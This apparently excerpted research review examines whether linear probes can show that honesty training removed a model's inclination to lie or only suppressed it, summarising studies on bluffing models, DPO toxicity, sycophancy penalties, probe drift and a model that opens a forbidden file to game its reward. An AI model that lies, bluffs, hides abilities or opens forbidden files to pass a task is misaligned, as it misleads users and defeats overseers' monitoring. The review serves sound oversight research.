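As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from these numbers. It multiplies each activation z by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labeled examples without changing the language model.

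A common measure of a probe's quality is its AUROC, the chance that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if all the scores drift and zero no longer separates the two groups.

After more training, researchers can keep the old probe or fit a new one to the new activations. A new probe tests whether the information is still there, while the old one also tests whether the model still represents it in much the same way.

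### Bluffing models that still represent the truth

Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe to check whether the models that had collapsed into bluffing on Datalog problems still encoded the right answer. They fitted the probe to the depth-2 starting model before reinforcement learning, using activations from the end of the prompt, when the model had not yet written anything. On new problems, it was 99 percent accurate at identifying whether the goal followed from the rules. They then applied it, unchanged, to the trained models.

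In the ten models that had collapsed from this starting point, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but its old cutoff, which treated a positive score as meaning that the goal followed, no longer worked. Problems where the goal did follow scored +22 to +27 on average, but those where it didn't now scored +2 to +13, so the probe misjudged 55 to 98 percent of them. In the models that ended honest, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered, problems where the goal didn't follow still had negative average scores, and the old cutoff was 91 to 99.6 percent accurate.

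The collapsed models therefore still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem, although they gave the same answer to both. If training had erased this difference, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5. New probes fitted to the collapsed models were also at least 97.5 percent accurate. On the harder depth-3 problems, where the original probe was only 90 percent accurate, its AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95.

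The shift in scores suggests that the probe tracked the answer the model was about to give as well as the right answer. The starting model was almost always honest, so the two answers nearly always matched, and a probe fitted to that model couldn't separate them. When the models began to bluff, the scores moved toward the answer they now gave. Even so, the two kinds of problem kept different scores, which could only happen if the models still processed them differently.

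This result concerns models that became dishonest, whereas the question about penalized training is what remains in a model that became honest. The probe's accuracy in the honest models doesn't show that they kept a readiness to lie, because a model needs to know the truth to tell it as well as to lie about it. The laptop agent has to represent the battery's one-hour life whether it is honest by disposition, because it expects a judge, or because it has stopped sampling lies.

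### Removing a behavior or bypassing it

Earlier research on other behaviors suggests that training often leaves old abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, considered three ways fine-tuning might affect an unwanted ability: delete it, add a small transformation on top of it, or strengthen a different ability that takes its place. They worked mostly with small artificial models whose abilities they could specify. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and the researchers trained it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

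The researchers found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. The models usually learned a small addition to it, which the researchers call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, could bring the old behavior back. A linear probe could also recover the answers that the original model would have given. Experiments on a model trained on simple children's stories supported these findings in a more realistic setting.

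Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how preference training made GPT2-medium, a small early language model, less toxic. In each layer, part of the model adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to its running representation of the text:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v are model weights, so they are the same for every prompt, while the coefficients m depend on the text. Some of the vectors make insults and swear words more likely when their coefficients are large. Lee and colleagues found these vectors by fitting a probe to comments labeled as toxic or harmless and looking for vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe.

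They then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations. Its toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke insults fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Small shifts across many layers had changed the model's representation of the text, which gave the toxic vectors smaller coefficients. Because training had left these vectors in place, the researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

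An honesty penalty might work the same way, leaving whatever produced "all day" intact but rarely active. The analogy is loose, because toxicity in GPT2-medium depends largely on vocabulary, while a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words. DPO also trained the model on fixed pairs of texts, whereas a penalty acts on responses the model samples.

More recent work also finds that abilities survive when the behavior changes. Bottman and Oblomkov cite research by Shi and colleagues (2026) on models that stopped saying "I don't know" after fine-tuning. Even probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still separate the questions the models could answer from those they couldn't. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite two studies in which models deliberately hid an ability and editing their activations could restore it. Another of their sources finds that reinforcement learning tends to preserve the starting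 model's features, while supervised fine-tuning adds new ones. If that holds for honesty training, a penalty applied through reinforcement learning is unlikely to delete many of the starting model's features.

### A sycophancy penalty measured in two ways

For a course project, a Stanford student compared a sycophancy penalty's effects on a model's text and on an internal measure. Sycophancy here means deferring to the user's stated belief, which overlaps with lying when that belief contradicts the model's knowledge. The project is unreviewed, but it is one of the few experiments to take both measurements under this kind of penalty.

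The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on science questions with two possible answers. In every prompt, the user claimed to be fairly sure of the wrong one. The model received 1 point for the right answer, and in some runs it lost up to 1 point depending on how much a judge thought its reasoning deferred to the user. The penalized reward in those runs was T − λD, where T is the score for the answer, D is the judge's deference score, and λ = 1.

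The student measured sycophancy inside the model with a persona vector, which is the original model's average activations when prompted to be sycophantic minus its average activations when prompted to be honest. The measure for any new response is how far its activations point in the direction of this vector. Adding a multiple of the vector to the original model's activations raised its sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the direction influences behavior.

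| Training reward | Change in the judge's score (0 to 100) | Change in the internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | −3.0 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Right answers minus the penalty, first run | −4.4 | +0.29 |
| Right answers minus the penalty, second run | −7.5 | +0.22 |
| Right answers minus the penalty and the internal measure | −1.7 (not significant) | −2.76 |

The judge rated the text as less deferential with the penalty, while the internal measure moved slightly toward sycophancy, by about a tenth of its normal variation between prompts. The measure rose by about the same amount when the student ran the original model on the trained model's responses. The rise therefore came from the wording of the responses and not from a change in how the trained model processed text, so it doesn't support the conclusion that the penalty taught the model to hide a sycophantic inclination.

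In the last row, the student added the internal measure to the penalty. The measure dropped sharply, but the judge's ratings did not improve significantly. About a quarter of the drop came from changes in how the model processed text, so training had partly changed the measure itself. This combination was run only once, with one weighting of the two penalties, and a different weighting might have worked better.

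### Whether a probe stays valid through training

A probe may stop working after training because the model now represents the same thing differently, not because the model has lost it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that others had trained on school mathematics with GRPO. New probes separated reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly in both models, but the direction that separated them had changed a great deal. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

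It is less clear what this distinction consists of. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.99, so the probes may have been picking up on vocabulary. Nabi also notes that detecting a distinction inside a model doesn't show which computation the model uses to make it.

An old probe can still work after the direction it was trained to detect has changed. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models to give fewer harmful answers and measured the direction that separates harmful answers from safe ones. In one case, this direction rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A probe can use any direction that separates the two groups, and there may be many such directions.

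Fel and colleagues also tested something close to an honesty penalty. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file the model had been told not to open. Under ordinary GRPO, the model went from opening the file in about 15 percent of attempts to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted an internal score for forbidden file access from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. On chess puzzles, which it had never trained on, it opened a similar forbidden file at most 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the original model.

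The trained models' activations still differed between forbidden and permitted file access. The researchers ran the models on transcripts written by the original model and used probes to classify the access from the activations. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98 percent to between 87 and 90 percent when training used the internal score only as part of the reward. It fell to 57 percent, not far above guessing, when training could also lower the score by directly adjusting the activations behind it. New probes were 97 to 98 percent accurate in both cases.

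Fel and colleagues describe three ways an old probe can fail. The model may represent the concept in a different direction, stop representing it at that layer, or represent it in a form that no linear probe can read. They recommend trying a new linear probe, then a more flexible one, then other layers, before deciding the concept is gone. In most of their language model experiments, a new linear probe was enough.

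These results are fairly encouraging for monitoring a model trained with an ordinary honesty penalty. The judge reads only the text and the probe plays no part in the reward, so training doesn't directly reward the model for evading the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models show that the cutoff can still go wrong, so evaluators would need to recheck it after each round of training. That takes labeled examples of lies, which an honest model rarely produces. Evaluators could use lies the model told before the penalty, as Fel and colleagues did with forbidden file access, but they would then be measuring whether the model recognizes a lie, not whether it is inclined to tell one.

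### What internal evidence could separate disposition from suppression

A probe shows that a model represents something, but not what the model does with it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision. Likewise, a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. An honest sales agent may need to recognize that "all day" would be a lie, and perhaps that it would make the sale. Fel and colleagues' puzzle-solving model still recognized forbidden file access while almost never choosing it, even in a new game, so a probe can find a concept of bad behavior in a model whose good behavior transfers.

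A more informative test would be to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes. If researchers found a direction in the laptop agent's activations that represents a judge checking its replies, they could remove that direction while the agent talks to customers. The agent should then start to lie if its honesty depends on expecting a judge, but stay honest if its honesty is a stable disposition.

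| Measurement | Stable disposition | Context-bound suppression | Exploration collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the true answer | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Probe that separates lies from honest replies | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Remove the representation of a judge | Honesty holds | Lying returns | Honesty holds on familiar prompts |

The test doesn't distinguish a stable disposition from exploration collapse. Doing that still requires unfamiliar prompts or a later training run with some successful lies added. Reactivating the features that once produced lies, as Lee and colleagues did with toxicity, wouldn't distinguish them either. It would show that the mechanism for lying still exists, but a strong enough intervention can make many models misbehave. The strength needed would be more informative if researchers compared the penalized model with a copy that had never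 been penalized, although they still wouldn't know whether anything in deployment would have the same effect.

It is also hard to remove a representation completely. In an image model, Fel and colleagues erased the information a linear probe could use to identify a picture's background at one layer. After training, a more flexible probe could still identify the background there, and linear probes worked again within two layers. If the laptop agent stayed honest after such an operation, it might still represent the judge in some other form. If it started lying, the operation might have damaged its answers in general, so researchers would also need to remove a random direction of similar strength and check that the agent stayed honest.
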